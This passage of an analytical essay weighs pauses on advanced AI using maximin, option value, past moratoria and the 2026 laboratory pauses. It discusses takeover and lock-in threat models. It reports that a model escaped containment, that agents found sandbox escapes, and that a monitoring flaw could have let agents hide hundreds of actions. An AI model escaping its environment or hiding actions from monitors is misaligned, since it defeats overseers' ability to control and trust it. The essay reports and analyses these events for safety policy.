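Under either forecast, a six-month pause comes close to meeting the condition. People would still get all of AI's benefits, only six months later, and few would accept a real risk of extinction to become rich six months sooner.

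For a ten-year pause, the choice of forecast starts to matter. A loss of 10% is about four years of ordinary growth, and someone with a comfortable income might not care much about it. A loss of 59% is harder to dismiss, although it too is a delay. A healthy 30-year-old would probably still live to enjoy most of the gains, but a 75-year-old might not, so the condition could hold for the first and fail for the second. The weak links argument makes a pause of this length seem to forgo less, because the gains come slowly at first, but the pause would also postpone the later, faster growth by ten years.

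On the low estimate, maximin is still somewhat defensible as a case for a permanent ban. After 25 years without advanced AI, people would be about 1.8 times as rich as they are now, and one could reasonably call that enough. On the high estimate, they would have about a ninth of what they could have had with advanced AI, and the gap would keep growing. They would also never get cures for diseases that human researchers would never cure alone. It is hard to see how anyone who believed this forecast could care very little about the gains.

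A society that built expert-level AI but banned superintelligence might keep most of the growth in GATE. That growth comes from very large numbers of "digital workers" doing the tasks that people do now, which doesn't obviously require a system far more intelligent than any human. The society would still give up whatever only superintelligence could achieve, perhaps including the very long lives in Bostrom's model. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a related proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040.

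Stopping there is difficult because an AI that can do all the work of an expert software researcher can work on its own successor. In Davidson and colleagues' simulation, this leads to explosive growth within six years. A reliable ban might therefore have to cover automated AI research too. How much benefit this would forgo is disputed. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that most of the value will come from using AI throughout the economy, while Amodei expects much of it to come from research. If Epoch AI is right, such a ban could come much closer to meeting the gains condition than a ban on all advanced AI.

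### Who would lose most from a pause?

The condition can hold on average and still plainly fail for some people. The seriously ill are the clearest example, because someone with a fatal disease can't wait ten years for a cure. But the people harmed by a pause are not necessarily those who die during it. If advanced AI would have produced a cure in 2036, a six-month pause starting now delays the cure until the middle of that year or later, and harms those who die of the disease in the extra six months. Patients who die during the pause would have died anyway, unless AI could have saved them almost at once, which slow clinical trials make unlikely.

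The poor have the most to gain from growth, as in Jones's model, but it isn't clear that the gains from AI would reach them. AI for Less Suffering quotes Amodei's "dream scenario" of 20% annual growth in the developing world, which would make people there six times as rich in a decade. The evidence so far is less hopeful. Cunningham summarises an International Monetary Fund study in which Luxembourg gains more than four times as much from AI as Romania, because more of its people do office work. Anthropic says that current patterns of use suggest the benefits may concentrate in already rich regions.

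Within rich countries, many people could end up worse off. In the economists' rapid scenario, the United States has about 10 million fewer jobs by 2050, and the richest tenth of the population owns 80% of the wealth. In a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, which Cunningham also describes, full automation over 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year while wages fall by about 85%. Someone who lived on her wages would then be much poorer unless the government gave her a share of the new wealth. The total gains could still be large, but a government can't assume that a pause would hurt the people with the lowest assured minimum.

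### Powerful enough to help, powerful enough to harm

Acemoglu's forecast of the gains and the most worried forecasters' estimates of the risk usually describe different technologies, so an argument for maximin usually can't combine them to satisfy both the gains and outcomes conditions. If AI adds less than 1% to productivity because it can't do most of what people do, it is hard to see how it could take control from them. The economists' low estimates of the gains no longer apply if AI can outperform people at nearly everything.

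It is easier to expect both enormous gains and a small risk. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's study, for example, expected very capable AI but hardly any risk of existential catastrophe this century. They may be wrong, but it is consistent to think that a technology will be both powerful and safe.

*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) offers the most promising exception for the defender of maximin. Jones argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the dangers. AI has to improve nearly every link in the chain to make an economy grow much faster, but it can do great damage by breaking just one. Someone could use an AI that was superhuman at programming and mediocre at everything else to attack the financial system or a virology laboratory. While AI's abilities are that uneven, the gains could be modest and the danger severe.

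A pause at that stage would satisfy the gains condition better than either Amodei's forecast or GATE suggests. Whether it would also satisfy the outcomes condition depends on how severe the damage would be. People have recovered from financial crises, and a pandemic would have to be far worse than any in history to end humanity. The AI that people most fear, one that could take power from everyone and keep it, would need to be good at many things, and would probably be good at curing diseases too.

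## Which outcomes could be reversed: catastrophe, delay and past moratoria

If an AI took power from everyone and kept it, people could never correct the mistake that let this happen, which makes such an outcome especially hard to accept. But the outcomes people fear from AI are not all equally permanent, and some losses from delaying AI are permanent too.

### Extinction, lost control, lock-in and disasters people survive

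Extinction is permanent by definition, but a disaster could kill billions of people without killing everyone. A disease would have to reach remote islands and the crews of submarines, and an AI could outlast humanity only if power stations and chip factories ran without people. These obstacles matter less if the AI already controls most of the world's industry, because it could then spend decades overcoming them. Extinction therefore seems more likely to follow a loss of human control than a single sudden attack.

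People could also survive but permanently lose the power to decide what happens to them. In Carlsmith's version, AI systems seize power, and the weakest step in the argument is the claim that people would fail to take it back. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route that doesn't require any AI to rebel. Governments look after their citizens partly because they need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers. If AI does most of the work, people lose much of the bargaining power these needs give them. A government that drew its revenue from AI companies might become as indifferent to its citizens as some oil-rich governments are now, and the companies could use their wealth to get laws that suit them.

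The weakest part of this argument is the claim that the process is irreversible. People would still have votes and property when it began, and AI advisers could help them see what was happening. Kulveit and colleagues answer that competition would punish any company or country that held back, and that changes in the economy, culture and politics would reinforce one another. This explains why changing course might be hard, but not why it would be impossible. People would have many chances to act during a gradual process, though they might not recognize the last one.

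A small group of people might use AI to take power and keep it. Dictatorships usually end because the ruler dies, subordinates defect or successors abandon the founder's aims. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, argue that AI could remove these causes. A regime could store an exact description of its aims, keep many copies to guard against errors, and leave enforcement to AI systems that do not age or defect. They think such an institution could last for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

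Their argument concerns what is possible, and its weakest step is assuming that one regime has already overcome every rival strong enough to threaten it. It also assumes that AI systems reliably do what their owners want, which would rule out a takeover by AI. A pause that gave researchers time to make AI obedient would reduce the danger of a takeover, but it might do nothing to prevent a permanent dictatorship.

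Societies have recovered from very large disasters. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people between 1347 and 1351, and the population took well over a century to return to its old level. Societies could also recover from a dreadful AI-assisted pandemic or cyberattack. The comparison with the past is the weakest step in this argument, because plague survivors didn't face an opponent that learned from them. A disaster might not end if people could not switch off the AI systems that had caused it. When people can switch them off, the outcomes condition holds less strongly, and governments can use ordinary remedies such as testing, liability and insurance.

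### What waiting is worth

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that permanence matters even to someone who is neutral about risk. In one of their examples, logging a redwood forest can't be undone, while preserving it this year leaves open the option of logging it next year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that logging a forest is worth 16, and that keeping it will turn out to be worth either 30 or nothing, with equal chances. If people have to decide now, they should log, because keeping the forest is worth only 15 on average. If they can wait and find out, they will keep the forest when it is worth 30 and log it when it is worth nothing, for an average of 23. The chance to wait therefore has an option value of 7, and they should be willing to give up as much as that to have it.

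Sunstein (2006) applied the idea to regulation in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, arguing that regulators who face an irreversible loss and expect to learn more about it should pay extra to keep their choices open. But he noted that precautions can also cause irreversible losses, since a government can't recover the money it has spent on them or the lives lost because of them. So a regulator has to compare the permanent losses with and without the precaution.

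For AI, suppose that waiting costs 1 and a catastrophe costs 1,000. Let *p* be the probability that the technology is dangerous enough to cause the catastrophe if anyone builds it, and let *s* be the chance that waiting reveals the danger if it exists. If the danger comes to light, society doesn't build, and otherwise it goes ahead. Building now has an expected cost of 1,000*p*. Waiting has an expected cost of 1 + 1,000*p*(1 − *s*), because the danger may be real and still escape notice. Waiting is therefore better when

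1,000 × *p* × *s* > 1.

If *s* is 0.1, the risk has to exceed 1%. The table gives the threshold for other values of *s*, and for a catastrophe a thousand times worse.

| Chance that waiting reveals a real danger | Risk above which waiting pays, if a catastrophe costs 1,000 | The same, if it costs 1,000,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 0.0002% |
| 10% | 1% | 0.001% |
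| 1% | 10% | 0.01% |
| 0% | Waiting never pays | Waiting never pays |

If people learn nothing during the delay, they face the same choice later and have lost 1 by waiting, however terrible the catastrophe would be. The argument also works if *s* is the chance that researchers use the time to remove the danger, which would be even better because society could then have the technology safely.

Unlike maximin, this reasoning requires probabilities, though they can be very rough. With *s* at 0.1 and a loss of 1,000 from catastrophe, waiting is justified at the concerned forecasters' 20% but not at the sceptics' 0.12%. If the loss is 1,000,000, waiting is justified at either probability, so the two groups don't have to settle their disagreement first. But they would need some idea of *s*, and the forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study expected to learn very little by 2030 even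 from their best question.

Maximin can favor building now even when option value supports a pause. The worst result of building now is a loss of 1,000, while the worst result of waiting is a loss of 1,001, because society may wait, miss the danger and build anyway. Maximin therefore ranks building now above waiting unless waiting is certain to reveal the danger.

### The argument from ruin

Some writers think that the worst outcomes justify precaution without weighing its drawbacks. Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, compare these outcomes to a gambler's ruin. A gambler who loses part of his fortune can win it back, but one who loses everything can't keep playing, a state mathematicians call an absorbing barrier. Taleb and colleagues would reserve their principle for harm that could spread through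 a whole system and destroy it irreversibly. In those cases, they say, nobody should act without near-certainty that the action is safe.

They apply this principle whether the probability of ruin is known or unknown, large or small. They also think no gain could compensate for ruin. If they are right, the case for stopping a ruinous technology needs neither Rawls's probability condition nor his gains condition.

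One reason Taleb and colleagues give is that a risk that seems reasonable once will seem reasonable again, and repeated risks add up. Someone who takes a one in 10,000 risk of ruin once will probably survive, but after 10,000 such risks the chance of ruin is about 63%, and after 50,000 it is over 99%. These figures assume that the risk stays the same each time. If the first advanced AI system carried a 1% risk and each later system carried half the risk of the one before, the total would never exceed 2%. Repetition is a good reason to limit the total risk from a series of AI systems, but it doesn't show that every single risk is unacceptable.

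Taleb and colleagues' other reason is that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite. Any probability above zero, multiplied by infinite harm, is still infinite, while they hold that the gains are always finite. But a society that refuses to build advanced AI also has some chance of ruin, for instance from an engineered pandemic that AI could have stopped. Both options then have infinite expected harm, so we can't choose between them by comparing expected harms. We would have to ask which option makes ruin less likely, and for that we need probabilities again.

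Taleb and colleagues treat the risk from ordinary natural variation as practically zero, because life on Earth has survived trillions of such variations over three billion years. This argument doesn't cover engineered pandemics or nuclear war, which are too recent to have a long record. It is also doubtful that extinction would be an infinite loss. If humanity would otherwise last a billion years, the loss is enormous but finite, and a small enough reduction in risk would not justify an unlimited sacrifice.

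### Is a delay reversible?

People who want a pause often say that a society can end a delay but can't undo a catastrophe. The simplest objection is that a delay may lead to deaths that advanced AI would have prevented. Even if a short pause leads to few such deaths, they can't be undone either.

Deaths during a pause count against waiting, but they are no more final than deaths in an AI catastrophe, so their finality doesn't favour either side. A society that regrets a pause can end it and save the people who are still alive, but it could do nothing about a permanent loss of control. Someone who takes a person-affecting view may still think the deaths during a pause outweigh the advantage of being able to end it, especially if the pause is long.

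Matthew Barnett (2023) raises a more serious problem in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*. He observes that moratoria on technologies tend either to end quickly or to become lasting bans, as happened with human cloning. A permanent pause on AI would remove the option of developing it later, which the pause was supposed to preserve. He also argues that a lasting pause would need stricter and stricter enforcement worldwide, because better hardware and algorithms would make dangerous systems cheaper to build.

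Even a small chance that a pause becomes permanent can make waiting worse than building now. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 5%, *s* is 0.1, a catastrophe is worth −1,000 and safe AI is worth 500. Building now is worth 0.95 × 500 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 425. Waiting is worth 429, because it removes a tenth of the risk but loses 1 through delay. If the chance that the pause never ends is more than about 0.9%, building now is better. If a catastrophe is instead worth −8,000, waiting is worth 114 and building now 75, so waiting is still better unless the chance of permanence exceeds about 34%.

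An expiry date would make a pause on AI less likely to become permanent, because the pause would end unless a government or the parties to a treaty renewed it. Commercial demand would also help prevent this, since AI companies have customers and investors who would press for a restart, whereas few people wanted to pay for human cloning. But politicians could still renew the pause repeatedly, and public fear could outweigh commercial interests.

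Bostrom lists other ways a pause could go wrong. If it comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause later, when it would help more. AI development might move to less scrupulous developers, or to the military if the pause exempts national security. Enforcement strong enough to police AI everywhere could push the world towards totalitarian rule. This last risk is the most worrying for the option value argument, because a pause meant to avoid one permanent outcome would have contributed to another.

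A pause can also make the restart more dangerous. If companies stop training AI while hardware and algorithms keep improving, the unused capacity for sudden progress grows, which is called an overhang. Suppose the computing power available for a training run grows fourfold every year. After a three-year pause, the next run could use 64 times as much computing power as the last one, and nobody would have studied the systems in between.

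A treaty could reduce this danger by limiting the size of each training run after the restart, so that developers returned to the frontier in steps, or by covering new chips and algorithms as well as training. In Lifland (2026), *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, the AI Futures Project proposes pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while seeking an international agreement. If the negotiations fail and China seems determined to race, the plan is to resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. This gives the pause a way to end, though rivalry with China might then make the restart faster than is safe.

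### What happened to earlier moratoria

Past moratoria provide some evidence about how often pauses end, and whether people use them to learn anything.

| What stopped | Dates | What ended or prolonged it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Some recombinant DNA experiments, by agreement among scientists | July 1974 to February 1975 | Scientists agreed on safety rules at a conference at Asilomar, California |
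| Experiments to make bird flu spread between mammals, by agreement among scientists | January 2012 to January 2013 | Scientists planned a 60-day pause and extended it while governments reviewed their rules |
| US funding for gain-of-function research on influenza, SARS and MERS | October 2014 to December 2017 | The government introduced a review of each risky project |
| Approval of new genetically modified crops in the European Union | October 1998 to May 2004 | New rules on labelling and tracing, under pressure from a trade complaint |
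| New nuclear power stations in California | From 1976 | The law first requires an approved way to dispose of nuclear waste permanently |
| Nuclear power in Germany | Decision in 2011, last closures in April 2023 | The Fukushima accident led the government to speed up the closures |

The recombinant DNA moratorium is the most encouraging example. After researchers learned to join genes from different organisms, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked others to postpone certain experiments, such as putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria. Seven months later, the scientists at Asilomar replaced the moratorium with precautions that were stricter for experiments that seemed more dangerous. They still ruled out a few experiments but allowed safer ones, some of them in weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory.

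Scientists learned little about the risk during those seven months, because they had stopped the experiments that could have measured it. Most of the evidence came afterwards. In one test, researchers put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria, gave the bacteria to mice, and found the bacteria far less infectious than the virus. The US government relaxed its rules as such results accumulated. A pause on AI would similarly have more option value if researchers could go on studying existing systems. But researchers could test the feared harm from recombinant DNA on mice in a sealed laboratory, and no comparable test exists for an AI that might take control permanently.

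The American pause on gain-of-function research lasted much longer and resolved less. These experiments make a virus more dangerous or more contagious so that scientists can prepare for what it might become. During the pause, a consulting firm, Gryphon Scientific, assessed the risks and benefits. It could identify which experiments were riskier than others, but it had too little data on laboratory accidents to estimate absolute probabilities reliably. Officials lifted the pause anyway and decided to judge projects one at a time. The debate resumed after Covid-19, and in May 2025 a presidential order again suspended federal funding for dangerous experiments of this kind. A moratorium can therefore end without resolving the uncertainty that led to it, and can later be reimposed.

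In Europe, restrictions on modified crops outlasted much of the uncertainty behind them. A 2010 European Commission review of more than 130 research projects concluded that genetic modification was not in itself riskier than conventional plant breeding. Five years later, the European Union let its members ban the growing of modified crops it had approved, and more than half of them did. This case fits neither of Barnett's categories neatly, because the moratorium ended but the crops remained rare. Taleb and colleagues, who wanted severe limits on these crops, argue that a lack of harm so far can't count against a risk of ruin. That makes it hard to say what evidence could ever end the restrictions.

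California's law bars new nuclear plants until there is an approved way to dispose of their most dangerous waste permanently, but half a century later the United States still has no repository for it. A rule that forbade advanced AI until someone proved it safe could last just as long. In *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022) estimated that coal replaced much of the electricity Germany lost by closing reactors, and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year. A later government could build new reactors after rebuilding the industry's workforce and suppliers, but it couldn't reverse those deaths.

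These six cases are too few, and too well known, to be used to estimate the probability that an AI pause would become permanent. But they suggest that work resumes most easily when someone can propose rules under which it looks safe enough, even if the risk is still uncertain. They are less helpful about international competition. Many people believe that a rival could gain a decisive military advantage by ignoring an AI moratorium, but none of these governments believed that about the earlier moratoria.

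### The laboratory pauses of 2026

AI companies have begun to pause their own work. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped its closed environment, and moved resources to safety. In September, the company paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet.

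OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after its September pause but did not announce this until 23 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents try to break out of their research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI says it fixed these flaws and strengthened its monitoring before it resumed training.

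Eleven days was therefore long enough to learn something useful about a narrow danger. In the earlier example's terms, *s* was high and waiting did little harm. But outsiders can't be sure that the repairs were sufficient. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) adds that METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had found other weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year. Agents could have used one of these weaknesses to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. A test of containment also couldn't show whether people could control a far more capable system.

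Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model until at least January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect it from theft, and was not responding to an incident. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). Smaller research projects continue, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), and dozens of engineers have moved from making models more capable to working on safety, security and compliance.

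Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because developers can change the risk by how they build it. This is the best argument for a short delay, since a delay gives them time to make those changes. Yet he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and asks for a slower pace instead. He describes six weeks as very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small. If so, six weeks is hardly long enough to find out whether superintelligence can be made safe, though it may be enough to secure a model against theft.

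These pauses have been easy to reverse but are hard to trust, because the company that starts one also decides when it ends. A sceptical blog post, techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the day when training begins. The post accepts that Anthropic postponed something, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone will judge whether its security and alignment are good enough to resume. California may have made the opposite mistake when it made new reactors depend on a solution to the waste problem that the companies wanting to build them could not provide.

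## How pause proposals and their critics answer each condition

As California's reactor law shows, the conditions for resuming work matter a great deal. The best-known proposal to ban superintelligence, a statement the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, sets two such conditions. It calls for a prohibition until scientists broadly agree that developers will build superintelligence "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. More than 134,000 people have signed the statement.

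The signatories' test for lifting the ban is better evidence of the rule they are following than how bad they think the outcome could be. Someone who followed maximin would keep the ban for as long as extinction remained a realistic outcome. But scientists can agree that an aircraft is safe while knowing that it might crash, so someone who would lift the ban once scientists agreed that AI was safe is willing to accept some risk.

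### What each side wants

An earlier letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The laboratories carried on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone. Their organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed a treaty led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and forbid research that leads towards superintelligence, but still allow people to use current AI.

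In July 2026, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies, including Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints it in full. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) asked companies to begin slowing down and said that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

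Among the critics, the investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that fears of killer AI are baseless and that developing AI is a moral duty. The AI researcher Nora Belrose argued the same year that a pause would backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* recommends resilience instead of restrictions. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposal within days.

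| Text | How likely is catastrophe? | What would stopping forgo? | What could nobody undo? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Future of Life Institute, 2023 letter | No figure, but developers should have to show that their systems are safe | Little, since existing systems stay in use | Loss of control of civilisation |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 statement | No figure | Superintelligence, but not useful AI tools | Possibly human extinction |
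| Yudkowsky and Soares, book | Near certain with present methods | Nothing, because nobody would survive to benefit | Extinction, with no second attempt |
| Their institute's treaty | High, though 10% would be enough | New capabilities, but not current uses | Extinction |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | A "real risk" of losing control, no figure | Nothing yet | Not discussed |
| Amodei, September essay | Serious, but developers can reduce it | Little, since progress would still seem fast | Loss of control, with growing damage |
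| Andreessen | Dismissed as untestable | Enormous benefits | Chinese dominance |
| Belrose | Low, if safety research continues | Safety research on new systems | Global tyranny set up to enforce a pause |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Nobody can estimate it | Benefits that spread over decades | Little, if society is resilient |
| Trump | It won't happen | Victory over China | Loss of the American lead |

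None of these ten arguments depends on maximin. Most people who want to stop or slow AI development rely on a high probability of disaster, a demanding standard of proof, or the small downside of a short delay. Most of their opponents think the danger is small or that stopping is dangerous too.

### Near-certain doom and the closed bridge

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need maximin because they think they know roughly how likely the catastrophe is. If stopping is worth 0 and the risk from building is *p*, building has the higher expected value only when

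gain from success / loss from catastrophe > *p*/(1 − *p*).

At a 95% risk of extinction, the gain would have to be 19 times as large as the loss to break even. Few people who consider extinction the worst possible outcome would believe that, so ordinary expected value already favours stopping. Yudkowsky and Soares can also accept that a superintelligence could in principle cure every disease, because they think nobody would survive to benefit.

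The case for their institute's treaty is also aimed at people who put the risk at about 10%. At that risk, building is better if the gain is more than a ninth as large as the loss. People who count future generations will probably still want to stop, but those who use Bostrom's calculation for people alive today may not, because it can favour launching at a risk of 19%. So anyone who puts the risk at about 10% has to estimate the benefits, which they could ignore if catastrophe were nearly certain.

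"Pacing the Frontier" says that AI could help create a dramatically better future, but that this is not guaranteed. Soares, whose criticism thezvi quotes at length, thinks this is a very gentle way to describe a dispute between experts who see a 2–20% chance that AI will destroy civilisation and others who see a chance of 90% or more. If engineers disagreed like that about a bridge, he says, the authorities would close it immediately, and nobody would be impressed to hear that it could make commutes dramatically better.

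The authorities would close the bridge, and they wouldn't need maximin to justify it. Even at a 2% risk, the convenience of keeping it open would have to be worth about a fiftieth of all the lives on the bridge, and a shorter commute is worth far less than that. The analogy is persuasive because it easily meets the gains condition. If the bridge were the only way to a hospital, the authorities might still let ambulances cross at 2%, but surely not at 90%. People who disagree with Soares often think AI is more like the road to the hospital, and they would need a different reason to stop.

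### Stopping the car

Olle Häggström, the critic of Bostrom's model, comes closest to maximin. In a reply to Amodei, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, repeats a comparison he had made earlier. You are driving at 90 km/h somewhere near the Grand Canyon, in a fog so thick that you can hardly see your hand. Amodei would slow down to about 50, while Häggström says you have to stop the car. (After reading Amodei's second essay, he decided that 85 was nearer the mark.)

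The fog stands for missing probabilities and the canyon for an outcome nobody could accept. The gains condition also holds, though Häggström doesn't mention it, because the driver seems to have nowhere urgent to go. If a passenger were bleeding to death, stopping could also be fatal, and the driver would have to consider how close the edge was likely to be. The comparison therefore supports maximin only for someone who already believes that arriving late would do little harm.

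Slowing down may also be enough, if developers can see a danger in time to stop. On a dry road, a car travelling at 90 km/h needs about 70 metres to stop, and one travelling at 50 km/h needs about 28. A driver who can see 40 metres ahead is therefore safe only at the lower speed. If the driver can see only a metre ahead, neither speed is safe. Amodei and Häggström disagree mainly about how far ahead developers can foresee dangers.

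Amodei's proposals make sense if developers can see some distance ahead. According to NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?*, he suggests checkpoints at which the developer of a model that had reached a certain level of capability would need evidence of specific safety properties before advancing or deploying it. These would let the developer stop in time, but only if the tests can detect the danger. One signatory of "Pacing the Frontier", a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, says we can test whether an AI behaves well but cannot yet test whether it will keep behaving well when it matters. If he is right, the visibility may be close to what Häggström describes.

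### What counts as safe enough?

The signatories of the 2023 letter wanted developers to build powerful systems only once they were confident that the effects would be positive and the risks manageable. They said this confidence should increase with the size of the possible effects. They also wanted shared safety rules, checked by independent experts, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt".

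Criminal law applies this standard without demanding certainty. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone said it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a jury should convict when it is more than 10/11, or about 91%, sure of guilt. If wrongly approving a dangerous AI system is a thousand times as bad as wrongly holding back a safe one, a regulator should approve a system only when it is more than 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%, sure of its safety.

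The required confidence rises with the stakes, as the signatories wanted, but never reaches 100%. This is expected-value reasoning that weights one kind of mistake heavily and also considers what people lose when regulators hold back a safe system. Under maximin, that loss would make no difference, and nothing short of certainty would be enough unless the remaining danger was too far-fetched to count.

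In a footnote, the signatories support their standard with the OECD's AI principles, international guidelines under which AI systems must not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". This requirement is weaker than the letter's. The risk of an operation can be reasonable even if the surgeon can't show beyond a reasonable doubt that the patient will survive. The principles therefore support regulating AI, but not the strict burden of proof that the letter places on developers.

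Both of the institute's texts also appeal to consent. The 2023 letter said that "unelected tech leaders" must not make such decisions, and the 2025 statement requires strong public support before anyone builds superintelligence. thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* reports that in the institute's own polling, 64% of people agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. This argument for caution, like Häggström's complaint that Bostrom ignores consent, doesn't need maximin, but it would no longer apply if people decided to build superintelligence.

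The requirement of scientific consensus could keep the ban in place even if they did. Months of debate hardly changed the forecasters' views in the Forecasting Research Institute's studies, so agreement that superintelligence is safe might take decades or never come. People would then go without whatever only superintelligence could provide. The statement's supporters can point out that people would still have AI tools, which its preamble says may bring unprecedented health and prosperity. This makes the gains condition easier to meet than it would be under a ban on all advanced AI.

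The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests replacing such tests with a numerical limit on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the risk, and the government could, for example, require companies to keep existential risk below 1% per month. This has little to do with maximin, because it permits some risk and assumes that assessors can measure it. The example limit is also less strict than it sounds, because a constant risk of 1% a month adds up to about 11% in a year and 45% in five years. A cap on total risk would be safer, but the government couldn't enforce either limit if assessors couldn't tell 1% from 0.1%.

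### Buying time

People who disagree about the probability can still agree to prepare for a slowdown. Suppose the tools for slowing AI development cost 1 to build, and using them at the right moment would cut the risk of a catastrophe costing 1,000 by five percentage points. Using them would then save 50 on average, so they are worth building if there is more than a 2% chance that we will need them and use them well. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed "Pacing the Frontier", says he doesn't know whether or when a slowdown will be necessary, but that it would be negligent not to have a plan.

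This helps to explain why such different people signed the letter. One OpenAI employee promised to fight a permanent pause, while another said the world might urgently want an indefinite ban. But the signatories could agree on the wording partly because it left so much out. Fortune (2026) describes the language as careful and slightly vague. The letter mentions systems that people cannot understand or control, but not extinction, so the letter alone is not enough to show that AI meets the outcomes condition.

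Amodei wants to start using the time now, though he thinks the 2023 proposal made little sense because nobody could say what they would do with the extra months. The models of that period couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying them to make later AI safe was like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Current models can do both, and he calls them "an almost endless gold mine of insight". In terms of the earlier option value calculation, he thinks the chance of learning something useful by waiting was close to zero in 2023 and is now substantial.

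Delay matters personally to Amodei because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, so a delay of a year or two could lead to many preventable deaths. At the present death rate, about 124 million people, or 1.5% of the world's population, would die during a two-year delay. Counting only deaths, and assuming that AI could have saved all of them, the delay would be worthwhile if it reduced the risk of extinction by more than 1.5 percentage points. If AI could have saved a tenth of them, a reduction of more than 0.15 points would be enough. Amodei expects a large reduction in risk, so his argument works even though he believes the gains from AI are enormous.

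Critics doubt that his plan would gain this much time, or that it would be enough. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days after training each new leading model before using it in research on improving later ones. Häggström finds this almost absurdly short. Even if six more generations of Claude followed once AI began to improve itself rapidly, which he considers optimistic, the waits would add only 84 days in total.

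Amodei's proposed law is more ambitious. La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* describes a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days, which would add up to 12 to 18 months over six generations. That is close to the extra year or two he asked for in September, if developers couldn't make up the time in other ways.

Lifland objects that researchers will need more than a year or two to know with high confidence how to make superintelligence safe. If he is right, a two-year slowdown might be worthwhile but would leave much of the danger. A slowdown of many years would forgo more of the benefits and would probably require China's agreement, because the American lead over China is much shorter than that.

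### Losing to China as the worst case

The critics also appeal to a worst case, which is losing the AI race. In WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), President Trump says that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson opposes a moratorium because, he argues, losing the race to China would threaten every American.

Maximin favours racing only if we ignore extinction and treat Chinese dominance as the worst possible outcome. Suppose that stopping could at worst lead to Chinese dominance, and that racing could at worst lead to extinction. Maximin then favours stopping, since people could still recover from domination by another country. If China might also build an AI that killed everyone, extinction is the worst result of both choices and maximin can't decide between them.

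Trump rules out extinction. According to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, he calls the warnings "a hoax" and says that robots are not going to take over the world. If he is right, he doesn't need maximin either, because racing carries no great danger to weigh against the loss of the American lead. His whole argument depends on extinction being improbable, and he gives little evidence for that.

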